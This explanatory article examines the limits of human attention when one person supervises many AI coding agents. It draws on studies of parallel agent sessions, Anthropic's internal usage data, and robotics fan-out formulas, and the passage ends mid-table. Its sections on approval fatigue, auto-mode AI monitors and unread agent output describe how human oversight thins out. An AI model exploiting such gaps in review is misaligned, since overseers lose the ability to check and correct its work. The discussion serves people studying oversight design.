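# Supervising many AI agents at once and the limits of human attention

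## What does it mean to supervise many agents at once?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a browser. A chatbot answers with text, which the user must then act on. An agent told to find out why a login page fails will read files, run the program, change the code and run it again until the page works or the agent gets stuck. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, describes this as a loop of gathering context, taking an action and verifying the result.

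A session is one run of an agent on one task, with its own history. A background agent continues its session while its user does something else. Anthropic says that Claude Code lists all background sessions on a single screen, with those that need a person at the top, and that a user can open one, reply to it and leave again. A counter shows how many sessions are waiting for input, or "99+" if there are more than 99.

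A supervisor starts agents, responds to them, and accepts or rejects their work. The span of control is the number of agents one person supervises at once. Most of the experience so far comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface. Programmers also already had a way to hand over work, the pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same program) into another. Reviewers read and comment on the changed lines, automated tests run, and someone merges the change into the main program. An agent can open a pull request as a colleague would, and the request then waits for a person to review it.

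### One developer, three sessions

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of developers who run several coding agents, describes a developer with three tickets, or written requests for work: a new feature in the user interface, a bug in the server code behind it, and some tests to write. The developer opens a session for each.

The supervisor's work begins before any agent runs. They have to tell each agent what to build, which files matter, what to leave alone and what counts as finished. The tasks also have to fit together. If two agents edit the same file, someone must reconcile the versions later. Long and colleagues give the example of a fictional developer, Amelia, who has five tickets. Two would change the same file, so she runs those one after the other, and she holds back a set of tests until the code they check exists. She uses her planning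 tool to see whether more agents would finish sooner, but adding a fourth saves no rounds of work. She keeps three so that she can still supervise them.

Once the three sessions are running, they need nothing from the developer for a while. Then the bug session stops with a question while the other two continue. Often only the developer can answer such a question. For example, one of Amelia's agents is building a tool that retries failed data imports, and it needs her to decide whether the tool should abandon the whole import or skip the one bad record when the retries run out. She is about to take a break when the question appears. If she had left a moment earlier, that agent would have sat idle until she came back.

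The feature session finishes next. The developer reviews the result and sends the agent back to add a dark theme. Each session may end in its own pull request, and the three still have to work as one program. In *The future of agentic coding*, Osmani (2026) uses nearly the same example and points out that the agent writing the tests may have to revise them because the other two have meanwhile changed the code. The developer merges the changes and accepts the work only after that.

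### Four claims on attention

The example makes four separate claims on the developer's attention: preparing tasks, monitoring the sessions, answering requests during the run, and reviewing finished work.

Developers can prepare when they choose, but they have to monitor for as long as any agent is running to find out which session needs something. The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed mostly turned to a session for one of four reasons: it had finished, it had asked a question, it had hit an error, or it was taking far longer than it should, such as a three-minute deployment still running after ten. Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers missed them most often.

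An agent asks for input when it reaches a difficulty, whatever the developer is doing, and its session may stop until they answer. In a sample of half a million completed turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a person's message and the agent's stopping), Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. These interruptions therefore require a judgement more often than a simple approval.

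Review comes last and is the easiest of the four to cut short, because nothing visibly breaks on the day a developer skims a change.

Osmani expects most of the effort to go into writing a good description and checking the result, with little needed in between, and concludes that one person can manage more work in parallel. But one developer interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, who ran five or six sessions, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Both accounts can be true. Each session may well need little attention in the middle, but the quiet periods of several sessions don't coincide.

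### Why people run more than one

A user running a single agent has to wait while it works. Developers in the *ParallelPilot* study gave this as their main reason for opening a second session. Around the start of 2026, Anthropic measured a median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, while the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Forty-five seconds is too short to start other work by hand, and few people want to watch a screen for 45 minutes, so developers use the time to run more agents. Those interviewed for the study most commonly ran three at once.

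In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2025) writes that he was at first skeptical of running several coding agents at once. Someone has to review the code that an AI system writes, so the natural bottleneck was how fast he could review it. He already found it hard to keep up with one model, and running several could leave him further behind.

Willison then took up the practice anyway, without having found a way to review faster. He still reviewed and merged one significant change at a time, but he changed the kind of work he gave the other agents. Some tasks produced no code he meant to keep, such as trying out an unfamiliar library or explaining how part of an existing system worked. Others were small and low in stakes, such as clearing a warning about an outdated function. For larger changes, he wrote a detailed specification first. Someone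 reviewing unsolicited code must first work out what it is for and whether the project needs it. Willison had already settled those points in advance, so he only had to confirm that the agent had built what he asked for.

This is a sensible but partial answer to Willison's own objection. It moves effort from review to preparation, and it depends on a supply of tasks that need little checking. Others ran into the limit he had feared. In *New trend*, Gergely Orosz discussed Willison's post and asked Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, about the issue. Ronacher still ran parallel agents sometimes, but less than before: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

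Orosz also wondered whether senior engineers might take to the work naturally, because a technical lead already follows several colleagues' projects, reviews their code and copes with interruptions. The habits are similar, but a technical lead's colleagues write code more slowly than the lead can read it. Willison complained that even a single agent already wrote code faster than he could read it.

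### Supervisory control

Engineers studied this kind of job long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term supervisory control for a person directing machines that carry out the work themselves. Underwater work was an early example. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including vehicles that do part of the job on their own.

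In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which a person, with a computer's help, interprets what is happening and gives subgoals to a computer that tries to achieve them automatically. He drew it in two layers, with an upper computer that communicates with the person and lower computers that do the work. He thought there would more likely be many lower computers than one, and that the upper computer would connect to each in turn. The idea therefore included one person supervising many machines from early on, and robotics researchers later coined the term fan-out for the number of machines one operator can keep working acceptably.

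In Sheridan's account, a supervisor plans, gives the machine commands (which he called teaching), monitors it, notices when it has failed or finished, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience. Most of the three-session example fits this description. Writing the tickets is planning and teaching, and answering the bug session is a small intervention.

Review fits less well into Sheridan's scheme. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. From the drawings and observations, they rebuilt the scheme with seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets (turning repeated guidance into material that agents can reuse). Waiting and reviewing became separate stages. They had doubted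 whether the older scheme would apply, because Sheridan's machines largely carried out goals or instructions that people had specified, while a coding agent has far more say in how to do the task.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies another difference, which is that Sheridan's framework was for physical systems with a clear ground truth. When an autopilot drifts off its heading, an instrument shows the error. A change to a program can run, pass every test and still solve the wrong problem, and a person may discover this only by reading the code. A supervisor can easily see that an agent has finished, but checking whether it has done the job can take longer than everything else the supervisor does.

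### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

A supervisor can control a running agent in two ways. In the stricter one, the agent sends an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one particular action, and waits until the person agrees. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode works this way for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the looser one, the agent proceeds without asking, and the person watches and interrupts if something looks wrong.

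Practice has moved towards the looser kind of supervision. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, written in July 2026, describes software engineering as centred on handing over a bounded task and staying nearby, able to interrupt but mostly not involved. In February 2026 Claude Code still asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. By November its interactive sessions normally started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and blocks some of them, such as those that go beyond the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the change to approval fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked to approve actions stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company's documentation still warns against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations.

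*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes five roles for an agent's user, from operator to observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone or is about to do something consequential, and the essay warns that approval can become a rubber stamp. An observer can only read the agent's log and press an emergency off-switch. A developer watching three sessions is somewhere between these roles, able to step in at any point but never forced to look.

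Anthropic defends letting agents act without approval for every action by arguing that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This is persuasive for one session but less so for several, because a person reads one window at a time and cannot be equally well placed to intervene in all of them. Both arrangements also fail when the supervisor runs out of attention, because agents that need approval stop and wait, while the others continue unwatched.

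### When the work outgrows the attention

The same choice arises with finished work. Suppose that properly checking one change takes twenty minutes and that three agents together deliver five changes an hour. Checking an hour's changes would take a hundred minutes, not counting the time the developer spends writing new tickets and answering questions. The developer can start fewer agents or choose tasks that need less checking, as Willison did. Otherwise, either the changes pile up in a review queue or the developer spends at most twelve minutes on each.

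Either the agents wait for human review, so adding more only lengthens the queue, or they keep their speed and their work is checked less carefully. The central question about supervising many agents is which of these happens, and at what number of agents it begins. Less careful checking is harder to notice than a growing queue, because a pull request merged after a two-minute glance looks the same in the records as one merged after an hour's reading.

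## How many agents do people run, and where does their time go?

Published counts of how many agents one person runs range from two or three to fifty. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people count as an agent and how closely they follow each one, so a count means little unless the reader knows how it was made.

### Three sessions at a time

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers for their September 2026 study. The developers estimated that they did 45.3% of their coding with several AI sessions in parallel, 48.6% with a single session and 6.1% without AI. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the group stayed between two and four. The most sessions each had run at once ranged from three to eight, though one developer also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

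Limited attention is one reason the developers ran few agents at once. All 14 described coordinating and monitoring agents as a burden. Ten had arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, but turning to one task even briefly still often meant missing an update from another. One developer called leaving an agent stuck in this way "wasting my agent's time".

The supply of suitable work also limits how many agents people run. Eleven of the 14 divided their tasks so that no agent would touch another's output. One developer had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Someone with three sessions may therefore have attention to spare but no fourth task that can safely run beside the others. Tools also affect the number. In a trial, developers using the planning interface and dashboard that Long and colleagues later built supervised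 about one more agent at their peak.

Long and colleagues recruited through an internal mailing list at one research organisation and invited people who already ran more than two sessions in parallel. Half of the participants were PhD interns, and the percentages are the developers' own estimates. The findings suggest how keen and practised users end up working, but they cannot show how common parallel work is among programmers in general.

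### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic has published much more detailed measurements of its own staff, who numbered more than 3,500 in October 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined logs of AI use with employment records, calendars, a staff survey and 17 interviews. They found that by August 2026, interactive agents, which an employee starts and steers, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one. These figures exclude agents that run entirely on their own.

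According to a Korean-language summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers used logs to count the hours agents spent generating text and using tools, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They included the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task. They calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

Each of these choices changes the ratio. An engineer with six sessions and an engineer with one session whose agent has started five helpers both log six agent hours in an hour, but the second has only one conversation to follow. If Anthropic's staff work 50 hours a week, six to one becomes 4.8 to one. Agents can also work at night. The ratio measures how much agent work each employee starts, so six to one doesn't mean that each employee has a span of control of six.

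The growth in agent hours is harder to explain away than their level. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, steered and autonomous agents combined first worked more hours than the staff in March 2026. Five months later, steered agents alone worked six times as many hours as the staff.

### Waiting for a person

These agents nevertheless spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person's input, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

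One difficulty is that agents' requests don't arrive sorted by urgency. An engineer quoted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) compared the agents to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened and sounds just as alarmed as another who has cut a finger. The engineer has to look at each request to find out how urgent it is. Employees also had less time to do this because they were in meetings more. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff without managerial duties spent 16% more. Some of the overall increase came from the company's growth.

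The 80% may not all be waste, because elapsed time may include nights. Suppose an agent works for three hours, asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 a.m. the next day. It has waited for 15 of 18 hours, or 83% of the session, because its supervisor went home. The 30-minute rule excludes such a wait from the count of agent hours. If the waiting figure has no similar limit, a few sessions left open overnight could account for much of it.

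An idle agent isn't necessarily a loss during the working day either. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A paused agent costs little because it generates no text, while an engineer who stops to answer it loses time on other work. Some people let their agents wait on purpose. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, mentions a developer who collects the agents' blocked questions into one briefing and reads it from 8:00 to 8:30 each morning. An agent that gets stuck at 9:00 waits almost a full day, but the developer is interrupted less often.

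How much a delay matters depends on the task. Leaving an agent's question unanswered until the afternoon matters a lot if colleagues need the result by then, but hardly at all if the agent is tidying up code that nobody would otherwise have touched. The 80% figure is good evidence that employees answer more slowly than agents ask, but it doesn't measure the benefit of answering faster.

### Reading what agents write

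Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They counted the tokens, or word fragments, that the agents produced, converted them at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments. The word counts in the last column below are calculated from the hours.

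| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Words, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of the week would get through about 40% of the output, and one who spent an entire 40-hour work week reading would get through less than 10%.

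The estimate overstates how much text needs attention, because nobody needs to read all of it. Long and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words for a single user task, and much of that text may only describe steps along the way. The estimate also understates how long attention takes, because 250 words a minute is about the speed at which adults read ordinary non-fiction. A programmer checking whether a change is correct has to stop, look up what other parts of the program expect, and perhaps run it.

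If nine-tenths of the output needed no reader, the remaining tenth would still take 42 hours a week to read. Engineers and researchers at Anthropic must be leaving most of what their agents write unread, or having other agents read it.

At Anthropic, human review seems to be both slowing agents down and becoming less thorough. The logs record idle time while agents wait for people to answer their questions, and people let a large part of the output through without reading it. We can't determine from reading hours how much of that unread output needed checking.

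### Work about the agents

Employees responded partly by building things to manage their agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work. Meta-work rose from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and the infrastructure group had the highest share at 29%. Hochstein's examples from the study include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, specifications for runs with many agents, and performance reviews of agents. According to Fortin, the company's written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 over a year.

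To measure meta-work, the researchers ran an automatic classifier on a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It labeled each chat as being about the work itself or about things like planning for other agents, monitoring them or documenting how to work with them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which retells a Guardian article, presents the result as employees spending 22% of their time managing agents. But a chat may take two minutes of a person's time or a whole afternoon, so the share of chats does not show the share of working time.

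The meta-work category also leaves out most ordinary supervision. When an engineer spends the morning answering an agent's questions about a new feature and reading its code, the classifier presumably counts that as work on the feature. If so, well over 22% of Anthropic's interactive sessions involve looking after agents.

Some of people's attention goes to agents that others started. One employee was still named in a months-old document about Claude merchandise, and agents kept asking that person for T-shirts and mugs long after the employee's responsibilities had changed. Counting the agents each person runs leaves out this demand on their attention.

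### Does the code get worse?

Although engineers read little of what agents write, Wilmers and colleagues found no difference in how often people deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code. They compared agent-written code with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and in the same directory of the program, to account for differences between engineers and between parts of the program. They tracked how much code people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they explicitly reversed a change. They also looked for signs of haste, such as notes to repair something later and comments that silence an automatic code checker.

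This is the strongest evidence in the study against the worry that checking has failed unnoticed. But engineers choose which tasks to hand over, and even within one directory and one month, they may keep the awkward changes for themselves. That would make the agents look better than they are.

A deeper problem with using deletions and reversals to judge a change in scrutiny is that people have to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it. If engineers had started to look less closely at all code, including their own, they would find fewer faults in both kinds of code, and the two rates could stay equal while more faults went undiscovered. The 90-day measure would also miss a fault that surfaces after four months.

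Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters went on to add much more code, but Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random. An engineer may well adopt agents because a large coding project is about to begin, and would then have written more code anyway.

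All of these findings come from Anthropic, which sells the agents. It published totals and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the report's motives and framing, with a stock market listing possibly weeks away. Even the finding that people cannot keep up with the agents makes Anthropic's product look good. This is no reason to think the logs are wrong, but most companies' numbers are probably lower, because Anthropic's employees have unusually easy access to the product and, as one of them put it, feel "eternal pressure" to use it for everything.

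### From two agents to fifty

Individual engineers give very different figures. Osmani says the workable number is in the low single digits. An engineer at Mergify, a company that makes tools for merging code, went from two agents to a dozen. The highest figure comes from *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), an article about the team behind Kiro, the coding agent of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Kathy Kam, a director of engineering there, says effort has shifted towards planning and design decisions made before the agents start.

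These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because people count different things. Anthropic has noted that there is no agreed definition of an agent. In 2025 even sophisticated agents were often a single conversation, but a system may now contain many agents that work together for hours. One person may report such a system as one agent, while another reports every helper inside it. Logs don't necessarily show how many agents ran either. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which requests to its public interface belong to the same session.

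The length of the tasks makes a large difference too, so "50 agents" can describe very different workloads. Suppose an engineer starts 50 agents over an eight-hour day and each runs for 45 minutes. On average, fewer than five are running at once, which is close to what the interviewed developers described. If all 50 run at the same time and each needs a decision every half hour, the engineer has 36 seconds for each decision and no time for anything else.

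*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), published by AWS, describes what one engineer did with an agent's results. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning for the team that keeps Kiro's servers running. An agent searched the logs, ruled out competing explanations and put a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read the agent's brief, weighed the decision it called for and typed a one-sentence reply.

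An engineer could supervise a fair number of agents like this one. It finishes with a short document and a clear choice, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information, so a mistake along the way does little damage. The team can put controls on the remaining calls. *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) describes a related system that lets developers hand over such investigations, along with sorting tickets and watching pull requests, to agents that continue without active supervision. A team could run a very large number of these agents while each engineer closely reviewed only a few code changes.

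People who run similar numbers of agents also differ in how closely they supervise them. In the interviews by Long and colleagues, one developer found long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for summaries. Another caught up on sessions by reading notes, and said "I'm not looking at code". A useful count would include the number of agents running at the same time, how often each one needs a person, and how much of its work that person inspects. Practitioners' figures rarely include all three.

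### Other companies and other kinds of work

Broader surveys provide less detail about each person. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half a normal working week, so heavy use extends far beyond Anthropic's own staff. But we can't tell from the average whether people ran one session at a time or several at once.

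Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about work at 58 companies that use Claude. Few of the people interviewed reported layoffs, though many of their companies were hiring less. They often got the most out of AI where a company had rearranged jobs and workplaces to suit it. This fits the shift towards managing agents that Anthropic found among its own staff, though all the companies are its customers and the finding doesn't include a ratio of agents to people.

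In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied agents that organisations have deployed for real users. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed systems. Their main conclusion is that teams make agents reliable much more through the design of the whole system than through advances in the underlying algorithms. How much human attention an agent needs is therefore partly a design decision, since a team can choose what the agent may do and how to evaluate its results.

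The study also shows why counting agents makes less sense outside programming. A developer with three sessions has three tasks to follow. A team that runs an agent for customers has one system, which may be holding many conversations at once, and the team could be described as supervising either one agent or thousands. Nobody on the team can follow each conversation as a developer follows a session, so they have to judge the system by testing it and examining samples of its work.

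Office work lies somewhere in between. The Decoder reports in *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* that business operations account for about a third of sampled sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer tasks. This figure doesn't measure how many agents people run. At Anthropic, non-technical employees have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings. These agents run all day and need little input, but they still produce text. The table shows that in finance and accounting, a week's output would already take more than a working week to read.

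There is little direct evidence about people running several agents outside programming. Long and colleagues cite a six-week deployment in which users had three research agents working at once. The users could not manage the amount of information they got back, so the researchers sorted the records of the agents' work into categories to help people make sense of them. A programmer with three agent sessions can at least run the program to see whether it works.

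## What determines how many machines one operator can handle?

A supervisor can look after more agents when each one runs alone for a long time and then needs only a brief look. Robotics researchers turned this observation into a formula in the early 2000s, when they hoped that one person could soon direct several robots. The formula predicts the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at an acceptable level, from how long a robot can run alone and how long the operator must then spend on it. Much of the later research deals with how hard those two times are to measure.

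### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect tolerance is how well a robot's performance holds up while its operator ignores it. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) illustrates this with a simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. The operator gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle and stops. The robot makes good progress just after an instruction, but the longer the operator ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped at an obstacle, so its average performance falls.

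Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be neglected before its average performance falls below a minimum acceptable level chosen by the researcher. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to bring it back to acceptable performance, including working out what has happened, deciding what to do and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich preferred to use interaction effort, because nobody can see exactly when an operator is thinking about a particular robot, but it plays the same part in the formula.

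Robot attention demand (RAD) is the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

A robot that someone steers by joystick has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 1. If each robot takes up a fifth of the operator's time, five robots take up all of it. Fan-out (FO) is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

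Suppose an agent runs for 24 minutes alone and then needs 6 minutes of attention. Its attention demand is 6/30, or 0.2, and the fan-out is 24/6 + 1 = 5. The supervisor attends to the first agent from minute 0 to minute 6, to the second until minute 12, and so on. The supervisor finishes with the fifth at minute 30, just as the first needs attention again. With a sixth agent, the first has to wait six minutes in every round.

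With five agents, this supervisor is always busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the supervisor busy 80% of the time, and three would take up 60%. The formula's result is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a recommendation.

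The result also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, note that a lower standard allows a longer neglect time. An operator can sometimes look after more robots by tolerating worse performance from each.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn against pursuing long neglect times for their own sake. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but it also takes longer to reach its target. They imagine another robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Its operator might spend so long writing the instructions that the robot takes more attention overall. The same could happen to a supervisor who writes a very detailed specification so that an agent won't have to ask questions.

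### Counting the robots that are working

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They placed a simulated robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

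They switched to activity time (AT), which runs from an operator's command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is:

FO = AT / IT

Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot may keep working while its operator attends to it. Olsen and Wood call the share of interaction time during which this happens the overlap (O), which gives AT = O × IT + NT. Dividing by interaction time shows how the two versions are related:

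FO = NT/IT + O

A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so its overlap is close to 1 and the earlier formula still applies. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its overlap is 0. For an agent with 24 minutes of neglect time and 6 of interaction time, the fan-out is 5 with full overlap and 4 with none. With no overlap, the supervisor still has five agents in rotation, but the one being attended to is always idle. Coding agents are usually closer to no overlap, since an agent that has stopped with a question does nothing while its supervisor reads and replies.

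To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had people search simulated mazes for ten targets with 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many robots were moving on average. Some early participants took their payment without trying very hard, so the researchers had groups of eight race for cash prizes. The three types of robot had the same controls but differed in intelligence. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and kept trying, and the third planned a route around nearby obstacles it could see.

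| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles and a small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The same people could keep far more planning robots moving than simple ones. Clearing some obstacles raised the fan-out of the planning robots by almost 80%, and a display too small to show the whole maze lowered it by more than a fifth. A person therefore has no single fan-out, because it depends on the robot, the task and the display.

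Olsen and Wood could not time interaction directly, so they calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. If the formula holds, robots with the same controls should have the same interaction time. In the first test, the calculated values for the three kinds of robot were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference. This is good but indirect support for the formula, because they never measured interaction time independently.

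A further test showed that interaction time isn't fixed. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the calculated interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that an operator with fewer robots spends less time choosing which one to attend to and recalling what it was doing. Each extra robot therefore slightly increases the time needed to look after each of the others, which the formula leaves out.

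Applying the speed test to AI agents shows that a faster model can reduce fan-out, the number of machines a person keeps busy, without reducing output. If a faster model completes the same stretch of work in 12 minutes instead of 24, and still needs 6 minutes of attention, fan-out falls from 5 to 3. The supervisor can still complete ten interactions an hour, and each still yields the same amount of work.

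### Adding the time machines spend waiting

In the original formula, the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time it spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the agent in the example also waits 2 minutes in each cycle, its fan-out falls from 5 to 24/8 + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of wait. A drone waits in a queue while its operator deals with another drone, when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help (which they call a loss of situation awareness), and while the operator works out what to do about it. The third is already counted in interaction time, so only the first two make up WT. Interaction time also includes the time an operator needs to understand a drone's situation again after attending to others, which they could not measure separately.

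The added term treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This is right for unnoticed problems. If an operator loses two minutes before each six-minute interaction, only four agents fit into the cycle. For queues, the term underestimates how many agents the operator can handle, because while one agent waits, the operator is attending to another, and the formula already counts that attention. An agent that runs for 24 minutes, queues for 2 and needs 6 minutes of attention has a 32-minute cycle, which still has room for five interactions. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone can control.

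In a test of this idea, 12 people, nine with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Each had one of four levels of computer assistance, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

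Unnoticed problems caused most of the drones' waiting time, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a wait in the queue and 82 seconds for working out and giving a solution. The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed only when the operator was not engaged in any other task, so most of the waiting happened while operators were free to help but didn't know they were needed.

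Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67% in the harder sessions. The 36% drop was for the most automated system, which should have left the operator with the least to do. The worst queues formed under a system that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each system, so the differences between the systems are uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few participants.

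A screen that lists waiting sessions first, such as the one in Claude Code, should shorten this kind of wait when an agent has stopped and asked for help, but it helps much less when an agent has gone wrong without stopping.

### Predictions and results

If the formula works, a designer should be able to study people with one or two robots and predict how they will manage a larger team. Crandall and colleagues tried this with 40 students who steered a simulated robot through mazes. The researchers repeatedly interrupted the students with arithmetic or a second robot to drive, and recorded how the first robot's performance fell and recovered. After 30 seconds alone, a robot following a series of points on a map still worked at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that were steered by joystick or told where to turn one junction at a time had fallen to nearly zero.

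The researchers repeated the study with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students operated it and played Tetris whenever they had to leave it alone. While the operator was attending to it, the version that took one instruction at a time performed better than the version with a longer list of instructions, but its performance dropped much faster when it was left alone.

For robots of different kinds, Crandall and colleagues replace the single ratio with a test of the whole team. Each robot's neglect time must be at least as long as the interaction times of all the others added together. Suppose a supervisor has three agents:

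| Agent | Runs alone | Needs attention | Share of the supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 20% |
| B | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 20% |
| C | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 23% |

Together, the three agents take up only 63% of the supervisor's time, but they fail the test because Agent C can run unattended for only 10 minutes and the other two need 21 minutes of attention. Agent B alone needs 15 minutes, so C will stand idle unless the supervisor leaves B partway through. A supervisor with time to spare can still have too many agents if one needs long, uninterrupted attention and another needs frequent help.

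Crandall and colleagues then measured how 13 people handled individual robots and used the results to predict how long a different group of 24 would take to find nine goals with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with less capable robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so operators parked robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one. The formula treats each robot's task as independent, so it did not account for this strategy. The predicted ranking of the different teams was still almost correct, which may be enough for a designer choosing among them.

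Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas on larger teams in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007). Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video. Operators scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end.

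Teams of six robots collected more objects than teams of four, but teams of eight collected no more than teams of six. Operators with six or eight robots also left more robots behind. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best number of robots was between four and six. The table gives the times they measured, in seconds, and the fan-out calculated from each formula.

| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
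|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
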